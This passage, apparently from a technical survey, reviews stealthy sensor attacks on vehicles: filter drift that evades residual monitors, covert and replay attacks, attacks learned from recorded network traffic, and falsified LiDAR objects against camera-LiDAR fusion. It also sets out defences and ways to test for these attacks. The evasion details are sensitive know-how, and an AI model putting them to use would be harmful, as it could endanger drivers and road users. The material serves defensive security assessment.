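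Jovanov and Pajic also proved that, for a chi-squared monitor, limiting the extra alarms is equivalent to limiting the size of the residual shift. A defender can therefore choose a tolerable increase in the alarm rate, say from 1% to 2%, and convert it into a shift and then into a drift. A monitor that adds up the residuals over a fixed window may slow the drift, but it does not change whether the error has an upper limit.

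Changing the estimator changes the condition, sometimes for the worse. Khazraei and Pajic, in *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication*, studied estimators that use a new batch of readings each time and look for the explanation that requires the fewest compromised sensors. Such a system can be perfectly attackable even if the vehicle itself is stable. As in the electricity grid, the estimator has no memory of its previous estimate, so a large jump goes undetected as long as the readings within the batch agree. A second check, which compares consecutive estimates with the vehicle's dynamics, restricts these attacks, but unstable systems remain vulnerable.

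Sui, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks*, extended the analysis to attackers who falsify commands, sensor readings or both. They call an attack stealthy if it changes the residual by a limited amount and strictly stealthy if it does not change it at all. A claim that a vehicle resists "stealthy attacks" is therefore weaker if it covers only strictly stealthy ones, because the vehicle may still be vulnerable to attacks that change the residual by a limited amount.

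### From a drift to a safety margin

An engineer cannot tell from a yes-or-no condition how much room the vehicle needs. In *On the Performance Degradation of Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealthy Integrity Attacks*, Mo and Sinopoli use the reachable set, which contains every disturbance an attacker could cause without setting off a chi-squared alarm. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so they approximate it with ellipsoids, which are stretched spheres with one dimension for each quantity.

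*Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems* (2018) uses the size of this set as a security score. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) calculates ellipsoids that must contain every estimation error possible while the alarm rate stays normal, then shrinks them by choosing different filter gains. If the model is right, these ellipsoids can overstate the danger but not understate it, because they enclose the true set.

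In the drift example, halving the gain *K* halves the drift if the residuals keep about the same spread, but the filter then follows genuine readings more slowly. Any gain above zero still lets the error grow indefinitely on an integrating mode, so the defender has to calculate the bound for a stated duration, such as the longest time the vehicle drives before something else corrects its position.

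A set's total size can also mislead. A large set that extends mostly in harmless directions may matter less than a small one that crosses the lane marking. In *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Networked Control Systems*, Milošević, Sandberg and Johansson (2019) therefore calculate, among other things, the probability that critical quantities leave a safe region, which is closer to what a safety engineer needs to know.

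Some controllers guarantee safety by keeping a margin as large as the maximum possible estimation error. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) points out that an attack can change that maximum, and calls a system attack-robust if the maximum is no larger under attack than in normal operation. If a vehicle is not attack-robust, its safety guarantee holds only when there is no attack, and it needs a larger margin to cover the error an attack can cause.

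### Replay, zero-dynamics and covert attacks

The drift uses only sensor data. Three other attacks can also stay hidden, and two of them require falsifying commands. The table lists their requirements and the effects that Eslami and colleagues describe for a car's sideways motion.

| Attack | Must know | Must read | Must falsify | Effect on the vehicle | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nothing about the design | The sensor channels, during steady driving | The same channels, plus commands to push the vehicle deliberately | Errors build up uncorrected, but the attacker cannot enforce a chosen path | The old data do not respond to present events |
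| Zero-dynamics | An exact model | In principle nothing, in practice perhaps live data | Commands | Fades or grows, depending on what the vehicle measures | An extra sensor or a clipped command |
| Covert | A model of the vehicle | Sensors and commands, if the vehicle is to follow a chosen path | Sensors and commands together | Up to complete control of the sideways motion | Any difference between the model and the real car |

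*Attack models and scenarios for networked control systems* reports tests of replay and zero-dynamics attacks on a real, wirelessly controlled system of four connected water tanks. The evidence for cars comes from simulation.

Weerakkody, Liu and Sinopoli showed, for networks of cooperating controllers, that a zero-dynamics attack is the only way to stay hidden if the system has no noise and the monitor does not know its starting state. Removing the zero dynamics therefore prevents perfect concealment under those conditions, though noise in a real system can still hide slow drifts.

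Eslami and colleagues' study of April 2026 examines which sensors achieve this in a car. It finds that measuring turning rate and sideways acceleration together leaves no zero dynamics. This is its most useful result for a designer, because many cars already carry an inertial sensor that measures both. With sideways acceleration alone, the hidden motion fades if the rear axle resists sideways slip strongly enough compared with the front, and grows otherwise. By the study's figures for a 2017 hatchback, the hidden motion would start to grow if the rear tyres lost about 23% of their cornering stiffness (the sideways force they produce for a given slip angle) while the front tyres stayed the same. The study names tyre wear and reduced friction as possible causes. The car itself can remain stable when this happens, so the driver may notice nothing.

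The extra sensor does not stop a covert attack if the attacker can falsify the commands and both sensor signals. In the simulation, the attacker removed almost all effects of the false commands from the readings. A small difference remained because the attacker's linear model did not quite match the simulated car, but Eslami and colleagues leave detecting it to future work.

Their model describes the car only by its sideways speed and turning rate, and leaves out its heading and position in the lane. An inertial sensor gives the same reading in the centre of the lane as half a metre to the left, so a car can have no zero dynamics under their model and still be fully exposed to the drift in lateral position.

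#### When the steering or the tyres reach their limit

Steering motors and tyres have physical limits, and reaching them (saturation) affects each attack differently. A zero-dynamics attack needs commands of exactly the right size. If the actuator clips them, their effects no longer cancel in the measurements, so the attack becomes visible, and the limit also caps the damage. Saturation hardly affects a replay attack, because the old sensor data look just as normal whatever the steering does. A covert attacker can stay within the limits by using small commands for a long time, but may be exposed if they do not know the limits.

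Saturation can also hurt the defender. Tyres often reach their limit before the steering does. More steering then produces little extra sideways force, the vehicle recovers more slowly after the attack ends, and the linear model used by the controller and monitor becomes inaccurate. Eslami and colleagues reach these conclusions by reasoning and do not test them separately in their three simulations.

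### How far to trust the calculation

The recursion assumes a linear model, as does ud din and Ahmed's simulation. In that simulation, the attack pushed the vehicle 1.25 m from its commanded path, while the residual monitor, set to a 1% false-alarm rate, went off on only 0.3% of samples. This supports the central prediction that an attack can cause a large error while rarely triggering the alarm. The timing is less convincing. The vehicle spent 9.21 of the 9.6 seconds under attack outside its lane, so it must have left within about 0.4 seconds. Moving 0.9 m sideways that quickly takes more than 10 m/s² of acceleration, which is at or beyond the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. A real car would probably take longer to leave its lane.

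Nonlinear dynamics do not generally prevent these attacks. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) proves that a nonlinear system is vulnerable if small differences in its state shrink quickly while the controller is working but grow without it. The proof assumes the attacker knows the system in detail. The condition is only sufficient, so a vehicle that does not meet it may still be vulnerable.

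The assumption about noise is the one most likely to make the calculation too optimistic. The 2.0% alarm rate assumes that the residuals follow a bell curve. If they instead follow a heavy-tailed curve with the same standard deviation (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the engineer must raise the threshold from 0.26 m to about 0.34 m to keep false alarms at 1%. The same 0.05 m shift then raises the alarm rate only to 1.1%, but the drift is unchanged. A defender should therefore repeat the calculation with residuals recorded on the vehicle.

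Each of these bounds also applies only to a particular monitor. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* notes that most research shares this restriction and that detectability in noisy systems was still an open problem. The attacks in the 2023 analysis, however, stay hidden from any monitor that looks at the same data, because the false data are so close to what a healthy system could produce that no test can reliably tell the two apart.

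Actual attacks may fall well short of that ideal. Ud din and Ahmed took the 0.3% alarm rate to mean that the filter had absorbed the error. Another possible explanation is that one of the signals stopped contributing noise, which would make a three-signal monitor set to a 1% false-alarm rate go off on about 0.3% of samples. Their monitor showed the same 0.3% rate when the attacker only withheld the signal. If this explanation is right, the false signal was smoother than a real sensor's, and a monitor that also checks for residuals that are too small might have caught it.

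The theory is cautious in one respect, since most of it assumes the attacker knows the full design. This adds little safety margin, because ud din and Ahmed's attacker, who worked from recordings alone, did about as much damage as a fully informed one.

### Giving the filter something that does not drift

A better threshold slows the drift in lateral position but cannot stop it. A second position measurement that the attacker cannot falsify stops it, because the second requirement for perfect attackability is then not met.

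The second sensor can limit the error even if it is much noisier than the first. In the 18-second example, suppose the filter also receives a genuine but noisy position reading ten times a second and gives it a gain of only 0.02. Each genuine reading removes 2% of the accumulated error, while each falsified reading adds 0.005 m, so the error levels off at about 0.25 m, well inside the lane. The second sensor's residual shifts by the same 0.25 m. If its normal spread is 0.2 m, an alarm set to go off on 1% of normal readings now goes off on about 9%.

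The reference must be absolute, meaning it measures the vehicle's position relative to the lane or the map. Wheel speeds and turning rates do not qualify, however accurate they are, because the vehicle has to add them up to get a position, which also adds up their errors. Satellite positions, lane markings seen by a camera and LiDAR map matches can qualify if they are precise enough to place the vehicle within its lane.

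Independence is harder to establish. Two readings that travel in the same CAN message offer little protection against an attacker who can rewrite that message. A map match that starts from the filter's estimate, as in Autoware's default set-up, may inherit part of the error it should correct. However, Jovanov and Pajic proved that trustworthy readings at limited intervals are enough to keep the error bounded, even if the attacker knows when they will come.

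## Finding out how much an attacker can learn from recorded data

Manufacturers usually keep filter gains and alarm thresholds confidential, but an attacker who can read the vehicle's internal network can get most of the same information from ordinary traffic. Confidentiality therefore gives designers little reason to expect that such an attacker will be detected.

### Why ordinary traffic gives the design away

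A car's sideways position at each reading depends on its previous position, heading, speed and recent steering. Anyone with a long enough recording can therefore fit a formula that predicts the next reading as a weighted sum of earlier readings and steering commands. The formula works without separate values for the car's mass and tyre stiffness, which the fit doesn't reveal.

The formula's errors resemble the residual because a well-tuned Kalman filter is the best linear predictor of the next reading from past data, and a fitted formula approaches the same prediction when it has enough history.

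For example, a filter that tracks one slowly wandering quantity with *K* = 0.2 and no steering computes each new prediction as 0.8 times the old prediction plus 0.2 times the latest reading. It computed the old prediction the same way from earlier readings, so the new one is a weighted sum of all past readings, with weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on, starting with the latest. A regression on recorded readings gives roughly these weights, and the first is the confidential gain *K*.

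The regression's errors match the filter's residuals exactly only if the filter's gain suits the actual noise. If engineers chose the gain badly, the regression predicts better than the filter, so its errors are smaller than the real residuals. An attacker who relies on them will underestimate the normal residual and stay further below the threshold than necessary, which probably doesn't help the defender.

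ud din and Ahmed checked the principle on a linear system whose true residual they could calculate. The fitted model's errors had a correlation of 0.999 with it, and their variance was within 0.34% of the true value. The history matters a great deal. In the related study by ud din and colleagues, a neural network that looked only at the current readings produced errors with a correlation of 0.25 with the filter's residual. One that also used earlier readings and the other signals reached 0.97.

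### From design files to recordings

Mo and Sinopoli assumed an attacker who knew the whole design. In *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues (2021) relaxed this assumption by training neural networks to produce false readings that cause a large estimation error but a small residual. To train them, the attacker needs the filter's predictions and gains, or a working copy of the filter, but no model of the physical vehicle. During the attack, one type of network still needs the filter's previous estimate at every step. The other, a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next, needs only the sensor readings.

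Training the attack networks over more time steps made the attacks much stronger. In a simulation of a car travelling at 90 km/h, the attacker falsified the car's sideways position and heading. Networks trained over 100 time steps never pushed the car 1 m off centre. With 300 steps, both types of network pushed it 2 m off centre in all 100 runs, and with 700 steps both reached 10 m.

Learned attacks could also outperform attacks calculated from the design. On a simulated inverted pendulum, an attack derived from a linearised model pushed the rod past 45° in only 14% of runs, because the linear approximation fails far from upright. The networks trained longest toppled the pendulum every time. So an attacker who knows the design but relies on linear theory is not always the worst case.

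Khazraei and colleagues also tested whether the attacks work in conditions that differ from training. They trained networks on a simple path and then used them on different routes in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, where the attacker could falsify only satellite positions. The cars left their course and hit other objects. Networks trained at 100 readings a second still worked at 120. The CARLA results are example runs and don't give a success rate, but they suggest that a modest change of route or timing won't stop a learned attack.

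In two Ohio State University studies, from October and November 2026, the attacker doesn't need the filter either and starts with only recordings of normal driving.

### The lane-keeping simulations

The November study uses the simpler method, a regression. The attacker recorded two manoeuvres, a weaving path and a double lane change, and then attacked during a single lane change, which was not in the training data for the attacker's model or the detectors. The attacker read the turning rate, heading and steering command but altered only the lateral offset. Ud din and Ahmed compared this attack with a fully informed attack and five crude ones. They used seven monitors, each set to a 1% false-alarm rate: five neural-network detectors, a residual monitor and an alarm for missing messages.

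| Attack on the lateral offset | Largest departure from the commanded path | Time outside the lane | Highest alarm rate of any monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on recordings only | 1.27 m | 9.22 s | 2.4% |
| Based on full design knowledge | 1.25 m | 9.20 s | 2.2% |
| Signal withheld | 1.02 m | 1.02 s | 100% |
| Random values | 24.88 m | 9.01 s | 99.9% |
| Replayed recording | 23.17 m | 6.36 s | 79% |
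| Signal frozen at one value | 63.95 m | 8.96 s | 66% |
| Extra noise | 0.16 m | 0 s | 32% |

The text of the study gives 1.25 m and 9.21 seconds for the first attack, a difference too small to matter.

The simulation is more believable for departures of about a metre than for those of tens of metres. At 20 km/h, a vehicle covers about 53 m in the 9.6 seconds under attack, so it cannot end up 64 m to the side of its path. The simulation's linear equations stop describing a real car long before that point.

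The October study used a neural network to generate the false offset on the same benchmark vehicle. Ud din and colleagues report a larger departure, 2.51 m, but a shorter time outside the lane, 3.37 seconds. The residual monitor had an alarm rate of 0.7%, and two detectors that monitored only the altered signal flagged 0.1% of samples.

Three detectors that compared several signals flagged 23 to 28%. This counts as evasion in the study, although it is more than twenty times the normal rate. Two of the three were trained on labelled examples of the attack, so their results may be better than a defender could expect against an unfamiliar attack. The third, trained without such examples, flagged 24%. In November a detector of the same design as the third flagged only 2.2%, probably in part because the vehicle moved about half as far and left a weaker trace in the genuine signals.

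The attacker also needed those other signals. Without them, the peak error in the October simulation fell to 0.83 m, just under the half-lane width of 0.9 m. This is somewhat reassuring for cases where the attacker is confined to one sensor.

### The truck tests

The October study includes two tests with trucks, neither of which involved an attack on a real truck on the road. In the first, the network used recordings from a real Kenworth truck to produce false signals. These signals resembled genuine ones but had a controlled offset, and no vehicle or controller responded to them.

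The second test connected real CAN hardware and a real-time computer to a simulated Scania truck. The truck drove over gentle hills under cruise control, with a target speed between 30 and 90 km/h. Its speed differed from normal by up to 7.7 km/h, reaching that maximum 965 seconds into the drive. The residual exceeded its threshold on only 0.43% of samples.

This shows that the attack can run at the speed of a real network and work with rounded values and message timing. It is weaker evidence about a truck with worn tyres, shifting cargo and a driver who might notice the wrong speed.

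### Where the simulations may flatter the attacker

The benchmark vehicle in the lane-keeping tests weighs about a quarter as much as an ordinary car and travels at only 20 km/h. Speed changes the relation between the signals. A heading error of 1° makes a vehicle drift sideways by about 0.10 m/s at 20 km/h and 0.48 m/s at 100 km/h. A formula fitted only at the lower speed would make larger errors at the higher one, although using the latest readings could partly correct them. An attacker with recordings from both speeds could fit a formula for each.

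The November results are averages over three runs with different random noise. The attack must have succeeded in all three, because the average time outside the lane was close to the maximum. But if an attack failed in 30% of drives, three successes in a row would still happen about a third of the time. The runs also varied only the noise, not the vehicle, road or load.

ud din and Ahmed chose the strongest attack that kept the detectors near their normal alarm rates. An attacker who really cannot see the detectors has to guess that strength. They could practise on published detectors, but the vehicle may use others. A cautious guess would do less damage. A bold one would do more, up to 4.6 m in the simulation, with a greater risk of detection.

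The authors also selected and trained all the detectors. No detector compared the reported offset with an independent measurement of the vehicle's position in the lane, which is the check most likely to expose this attack.

The most important assumption is that the attacker has write access to the lateral offset. Without it, even a perfect model is useful only for prediction.

### How long the attacker has to watch

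A long recording can still be uninformative. A car that drives straight down a motorway for an hour produces millions of nearly identical readings, which reveal little about how it responds to steering. *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks* (Mattos, Bhaya and colleagues, 2026) argues that passive recordings near a steady state generally contain too little information for this reason, so an attacker has to disturb the system to learn its full behaviour.

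The Ohio State results are consistent with this. The recordings contained deliberate manoeuvres, and the attacker only had to predict one signal in similar driving. Normal city driving would probably also be informative because it includes turns and lane changes.

With active disturbance and no noise, an attacker needs few readings. Mattos and colleagues give the number as *n* + (*m* + 1)*L* − 1 for a linear system with *n* internal quantities, *m* commands and a prediction window of *L* readings. The lane-keeping function has four quantities and one steering command, so with an assumed window of 20 readings, the attacker needs 43 readings, which take 43 milliseconds. In practice, noise and the need to stay hidden would make this take longer.

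Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, include noise. Their attacker passively watches a system with one quantity, then takes over its commands and feeds the controller invented sensor readings. The defender checks over a long period whether the noise still has its normal variance. The attacker's chance of staying hidden is at least

> 1 − 2 / (1 + *t*)^(*L*/2)

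where *L* is now the number of readings watched, and *t* is the defender's tolerance for a change in the variance, divided by the average squared size of the invented readings. With *t* = 0.1, watching 20 readings guarantees the attacker a 23% chance, and 97 readings guarantee 98%. If the defender makes the tolerance ten times tighter, 98% takes about 930 readings. That is still less than a second at the lane-keeping function's rate, though a real vehicle has more quantities to learn and noisier sensors.

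In their simulations, an attacker who fitted a model to only 8 readings also succeeded more often than one who replayed a recording of 20 readings.

An attacker who wants to stay hidden for longer needs a more accurate model. Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020), in *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, proved that the necessary observation time grows at least in proportion to

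> *D* / log(1/*ε*)

where *D* is the expected time the attacker stays hidden, and a smaller *ε* means that the defender demands more certainty before deciding. A known learning method achieves this rate, so the bound can't be improved except by a constant factor. Staying hidden twice as long takes about twice as much watching. A defender who lowers *ε* from 0.01 to 0.0001 halves the required observation time, because the extra certainty also delays the alarm.

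These results can't simply be converted into minutes of driving, because they concern linear systems and an attacker who controls both the commands and the sensor readings, which is much more than altering one signal. *Learning requirements for stealth attacks* (Sun, Esnaola and colleagues, 2019) derives a limit on how well an attack on a power grid's state estimation performs on average with a given amount of training data. Simulations on a standard 30-bus test grid came close to that limit. No comparable figure exists for a car's lane-keeping function, so a defender has to measure it.

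An attacker who knows a system's entire design may still need to observe its sensor readings before attacking. In *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems*, Umsonst and Sandberg (2021) attacked a real bench process with two heaters. Their attacker knew the design but not the controller's current internal values, and had to estimate these from the sensor readings first. An attacker who started before the estimate was perfect was detected. The estimate took longer when the controller also added up past errors, as many controllers do to remove a constant offset. However, this kind of controller also allowed more damage once an attack was under way, so it is not a clear gain for the defender.

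### Making recordings less useful

A defender can add random variation, such as small extra steering movements, to confuse the attacker's model, but this can help the attacker by showing how the car responds. Khojasteh and colleagues warn that strong noise can speed up learning for some methods, and they derive a condition under which an added signal improves the defender's guarantee.

In their simulation, random additions to the commands lowered the attacker's success rate, which they attribute to the attacker's model becoming less accurate. Rangi and colleagues ran a nearly identical simulation and concluded instead that larger commands make the model's errors easier to see. The second explanation looks more likely, because larger movements normally improve the kind of estimate this attacker uses. In either case, the additions had three or four times the standard deviation of the system's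 natural disturbances, and passengers would hardly accept steering like that.

Noise is more useful if the attacker can't see it. *Preserving Privacy of Finite Impulse Response Systems* (2017) considers how hidden noise makes the model an eavesdropper builds from the data less accurate. Too much noise masks the system's output. *On the confidentiality of controller states under sensor attacks* (2020) adds the noise inside the controller, so that an attacker who reads the sensors can't work out the controller's internal values exactly, even if they know the noise's statistical properties. It also shows how to choose the noise for the most confidentiality at an acceptable loss of performance. Umsonst and Sandberg used this kind of noise on the heaters, and it revealed attacks that had otherwise gone undetected.

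How much an attacker can learn from a car's data depends largely on whether the steering command travels over the network the attacker reads. If it does, the attacker can use the traces of hidden noise in the command to correct the estimate. The attacker in the heater case could read only the temperatures.

Separating the signals may therefore be a better first step. If the heading, turning rate and steering command travel on a different network from the lateral offset, an intruder on one network has less data to learn from. The October result without the other signals suggests that separation could reduce the damage considerably, although the 0.07 m margin is too small to rely on. The steering computer still needs all the signals, so separation would not limit an intruder there.

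Giving each vehicle different filter settings would mainly hinder an attacker who trains on one car and attacks another. An attacker already inside the target can record new data after each change. The car's physics stays the same, so new settings make only part of the attacker's old model obsolete.

### Measuring what a recording reveals

A defender can measure how much an attacker could learn by attempting the same predictions from the same data, without falsifying any signals. The engineers record only the signals that the attacker could read, fit a model to them, and compare the model's errors with the filter's true residuals on drives not used to fit it. They then repeat the comparison with longer and shorter recordings. If accuracy stops improving after ten minutes of varied driving, confidentiality delays the attacker by about ten minutes.

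Next, the engineers compare vehicles and conditions by applying the same model to a second car of the same type, a loaded car, other speeds, a wet road and a new software version. Where the model's errors grow, an old recording is less useful to an attacker.

How much an increase in the attacker's error matters depends on the monitor. Suppose the attacker's model adds an independent error to the ordinary residual, and both follow a bell curve. A monitor set to go off on 1% of ordinary readings then goes off on about 2.1% if the added error is half as large as the residual, and on 6.9% if the two are equally large. A countermeasure that raises the attacker's error by only a few per cent is therefore unlikely to be worth a loss of steering quality.

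Poor predictions from one model are weak evidence that the traffic is safe to expose. Engineers who had tried only the network without history, which reached a correlation of 0.25, would have wrongly concluded that it was safe. The test should use several kinds of model, each given a long history of every signal the attacker can read.

Recordings can also show which combinations of signals an attacker would have to control. *Security Index from Input/Output Data* (2025) gives a way to calculate, without a model of the system, the smallest number of commands and sensors involved in a perfectly undetectable attack through a given component. The method works only if the recordings contain enough varied driving.

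A high index does not rule out a slow attack. In the lane-keeping function, false steering affects all three sensor signals, so a perfectly undetectable attack would have to falsify the steering command and all three signals. The Ohio State attacker altered only one signal, because the attack only had to stay within the noise.

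## Testing object detection and tracking with falsified LiDAR data

An attacker has to change only one number to push a vehicle out of its lane, but has to create, hide or move something that looks like a whole object to make the vehicle brake for nothing or overlook a car. The false data then pass through a detector, a tracker and a planner, which all tolerate some mistakes. No short formula predicts the result, so an assessor has to measure it by running the driving software on complete scenes, with and without the attack.

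### Why one wrong detection proves little

Because a tracker requires repeated detections before it adds or drops an object, one false box or missed car usually has no effect on the driving. Baidu's driving software, Apollo, tolerates even more error. According to Zhang and colleagues, it smooths each object's path before predicting where the object will go, and may skip the prediction if the object is hardly moving. One published attack relies on small errors in a parked car's detected position growing into large prediction errors. Since Apollo may make no prediction for a parked car, the attack would probably fail there, even if it works on a detector and predictor that researchers have connected themselves.

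Researchers who attacked trackers had recognised the problem by 2020. In *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough*, Jia and colleagues displaced a detected box consistently over a few frames until the tracker followed the wrong path. Müller and colleagues achieved a similar effect by projecting patterns into the scene, and Wang and colleagues moved a physical object so that a tracker mixed up the identities of the objects it was following. Zhang and colleagues note that most of these attacks were designed for vehicles that detect objects by camera, so it is uncertain how well they would work on a vehicle that also has LiDAR.

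Hallyburton and colleagues therefore measure an attack at three levels:

1. Detection: how many false boxes and missed objects the attack adds per frame.
2. Tracks: how many false tracks and missed tracks it adds per frame.
3. Safety: whether the vehicle's picture of its surroundings changes from safe to unsafe, or the reverse.

For the third level they use responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017. The best-known rule gives the minimum distance to a car ahead:

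> *d* = *v t* + ½ *a t*² + (*v* + *a t*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*c*)

Here *v* is the vehicle's own speed and *u* is the speed of the car ahead. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, at *c*, while the vehicle behind accelerates at *a* for its whole reaction time *t* and then brakes only moderately, at *b*. The rules also set a minimum sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short.

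Suppose a vehicle travels at 36 km/h with a reaction time of 0.5 s, and *a*, *b* and *c* are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². It must stay at least 14 m behind a car moving at the same speed and 20 m behind a stationary one. A false car 18 m ahead is therefore harmless if it seems to match the vehicle's speed but unsafe if it seems stationary. The tracker needs several frames to estimate that speed, which is another reason a single false box is a poor measure of safety.

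### The scenes, the vehicles and the attacks

The study uses 36 scenes of 150 frames from KITTI and 135 scenes of 40 frames from nuScenes, or 5,400 frames from each. KITTI records ten frames a second, so its scenes last 15 seconds each and nine minutes in total. The labelled nuScenes frames are half a second apart, so its scenes last 20 seconds each and 45 minutes in total. A tracker gets a new frame five times as often on KITTI, so an attack can succeed on one dataset and fail on the other for reasons unrelated to the traffic.

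Two of the tested designs represent ordinary vehicles. The first uses only LiDAR. A neural network called PointPillars finds the objects, and a Kalman filter tracks them. The second adds a camera with its own detector, Faster R-CNN, and combines the detections from both sensors in a tracker called EagerMOT. (Two further designs add cross-checks between the sensors.)

Hallyburton and colleagues ran every design on every scene without an attack, then repeated the runs with each attack and recorded the difference. Without this baseline, an assessor would count the software's ordinary mistakes as successes for the attacker. The comparison works best if the software gives the same output each time it processes the same data. If it doesn't, the assessor should also compare two unattacked runs on the same data to see how much the results vary without an attack.

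The five attacks have these effects:

- False object: the LiDAR data show a car that does not exist. It keeps its distance at first and later closes in on the vehicle.
- Forward replay: the vehicle receives earlier frames again in their original order, so objects jump back to where they were.
- Reverse replay: the vehicle receives earlier frames in reverse order, so objects retrace their paths without a jump at the start.
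- Object removal: a real object disappears and plausible background takes its place.
- Line-of-sight shift: a real object disappears from its true position, and a false one appears nearer or farther away in the same direction.

Only the last two require the attacker to locate real objects.

### How waiting made up for poor perception

The attacker's lightweight detector has a true-positive rate of only 57%, so an attacker who acted on single detections would often try to remove or shift an object that was not there.

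The attacker in the study instead rated candidate targets by how long they had been visible, where they were and how they moved relative to the vehicle, and waited if none was suitable. The chosen target was a real object in about 95% of cases, though the paper gives 90% elsewhere.

An invented example shows why this works. Suppose 57% of detections are real, and a real object reappears in the next frame 80% of the time, while a false detection reappears 40% of the time. A candidate that reappears three times in a row has a 91% chance of being real. The attacker gets this improvement from a tracker's usual method of filtering out false detections, without a better sensor or network.

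Waiting also means that some scenes end before an attack begins. On KITTI, the unsafe-scene rates of the two attacks that need a target are 5%, 60% and 65% for the ordinary vehicles. Rates of 60% and 65% are impossible with 36 scenes but match 12 and 13 out of 20. Probably only 20 of the 36 scenes offered a suitable target, and the study left out the rest. This hardly matters to an attacker who can wait for days, but it affects comparisons between the attacks.

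### Unsafe scenes with and without a camera

Hallyburton and colleagues count a scene as unsafe if the attack changes the number of unsafe objects the vehicle perceives in at least one frame.

| Attack | LiDAR only, KITTI | LiDAR only, nuScenes | Camera and LiDAR, KITTI | Camera and LiDAR, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object | 97% | 100% | 56% | 36% |
| Forward replay | 33% | 31% | 44% | 31% |
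| Reverse replay | 36% | 32% | 44% | 23% |
| Object removal | 5% | 5% | 5% | 14% |
| Line-of-sight shift | 65% | 67% | 60% | 57% |

A false object made almost every scene unsafe for the LiDAR-only vehicle. At the other two levels, the camera reduced false tracks but not false detections. On KITTI, the attack added 0.87 false detections per frame in both designs, because both use the same LiDAR detector. The LiDAR-only tracker turned nearly all of them into false tracks (0.86 per frame), while the fusion tracker did so for about half (0.44 per frame).

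The camera gave much less protection against the line-of-sight shift. On KITTI, the attack added 0.64 false tracks per frame in the LiDAR-only vehicle and 0.84 in the vehicle with a camera.

For both replays on KITTI, the vehicle with a camera also had the higher unsafe rate. Hallyburton and colleagues mention that they had not tuned this fusion design and that it produced many false tracks even without an attack, so the result does not mean that cameras make replay more dangerous. The fusion results describe only this basic system, and a carmaker's tuned system might do better.

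### What extra knowledge gave the attacker

Against the LiDAR-only vehicle, the false-object attack made 97 to 100% of scenes unsafe. The line-of-sight shift made only 65 to 67% unsafe, even though it requires the attacker to locate a real object.

Against the vehicle with a camera, the informed attack succeeds more often than the simple one on nuScenes (57% against 36%), a difference that is hard to attribute to chance with this many scenes. On KITTI the rates are 60% and 56%. If the 60% comes from 20 scenes, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39 to 78%, so the KITTI results cannot show which attack is better. In that case, over all 36 scenes, the informed attack would have succeeded in 12 and the simple one in 20.

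Reversing a replay also gained little. Forward and reverse replay did equally well against fusion on KITTI, and forward replay did better on nuScenes, even though reverse replay should in theory fool a tracker more easily because objects do not jump at the start. An assessor who can run only a few attacks could therefore begin with the false object and one kind of replay, then try the line-of-sight shift if those fail against a vehicle with a camera.

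### Why the camera did not help more

A camera image shows little about distance, so a car in the image could be anywhere in the pyramid-shaped volume that extends from the camera through the box drawn around the car. Engineers call a section of this volume a frustum. A false LiDAR object at any distance within the frustum matches the camera's box.

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021, presented at USENIX Security 2022), Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues tested eight perception systems, five of which combined camera and LiDAR, in more than 75 million attack scenarios. The attacker was outside the vehicle, used a laser against the LiDAR and could not interfere with the camera. Some fusion systems accepted a false object less than 1% of the time when the attacker placed it without regard to the camera, but all eight systems were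 significantly vulnerable when the attacker placed it in line with a real car.

The attacker needed only the approximate position of the real car, and a random cluster of points worked about as well as points in the outline of a car. The attack also got past existing defences against laser spoofing, which look for contradictions that a well-placed fake object doesn't create. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues then sustained the attack over sequences of frames and produced dangerous situations in Apollo. The later study by Hallyburton and colleagues instead placed the attacker inside the sensor.

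The image does contain a clue to the distance, because the same car appears about twice as wide at 20 m as at 40 m. A fusion system misses this clue if it uses the camera only to confirm that a car is in that direction.

The "less than 1%" in the earlier paper and the 36 to 56% in the later one are both for a false object that the attacker places without regard to the camera. The difference probably comes largely from how the systems combine their sensors. Some look for 3D objects only where the camera has already found something, while EagerMOT can keep a track going on LiDAR detections alone. An assessor can therefore learn little about security from the words "camera-LiDAR fusion" on a data sheet, and should ask what the system does when only one sensor reports an object.

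The track score rises with each matching detection and falls with each miss, so detections from one sensor can outweigh misses from the other. In an invented example, a well-placed LiDAR detection adds 3 to the score and the camera normally detects 90% of real cars. Each frame in which the camera detects nothing then subtracts 2.3, so the score still rises by 0.7 per frame. A track that starts at 0 therefore reaches a threshold of 3 after five frames, or half a second at ten frames a second. In general, a miss lowers the score less when the camera is less reliable. If the camera detects only 70% of real cars, a miss subtracts only 1.2 and the track reaches the threshold after two frames.

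Hallyburton and colleagues also tested how much EagerMOT depends on each sensor. They added random errors with a standard deviation of 100 pixels to the camera's boxes, and tracking barely changed. Random errors of only 0.5 m in the LiDAR detections made tracking much worse. They conclude that attacks on the camera alone have little effect on safety in such vehicles. The test only partly supports this, because an attacker would choose the most harmful errors, and random errors are usually milder.

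Reverse replay is consistent with the camera data for a different reason. Vehicles mostly follow gentle curves, so an object that retraces its path stays in roughly the same part of the image. The attacker does not have to calculate a path that fits the camera data for each object.

The camera did help when the attacker removed a real object from the LiDAR data. On KITTI, this attack added 0.49 missed tracks per frame in the vehicle with only LiDAR and 0.06 in the vehicle that also had a camera. If the camera still detects the object, the tracker can keep following it, although its distance estimate may be less precise.

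### What happened in a vehicle that could react

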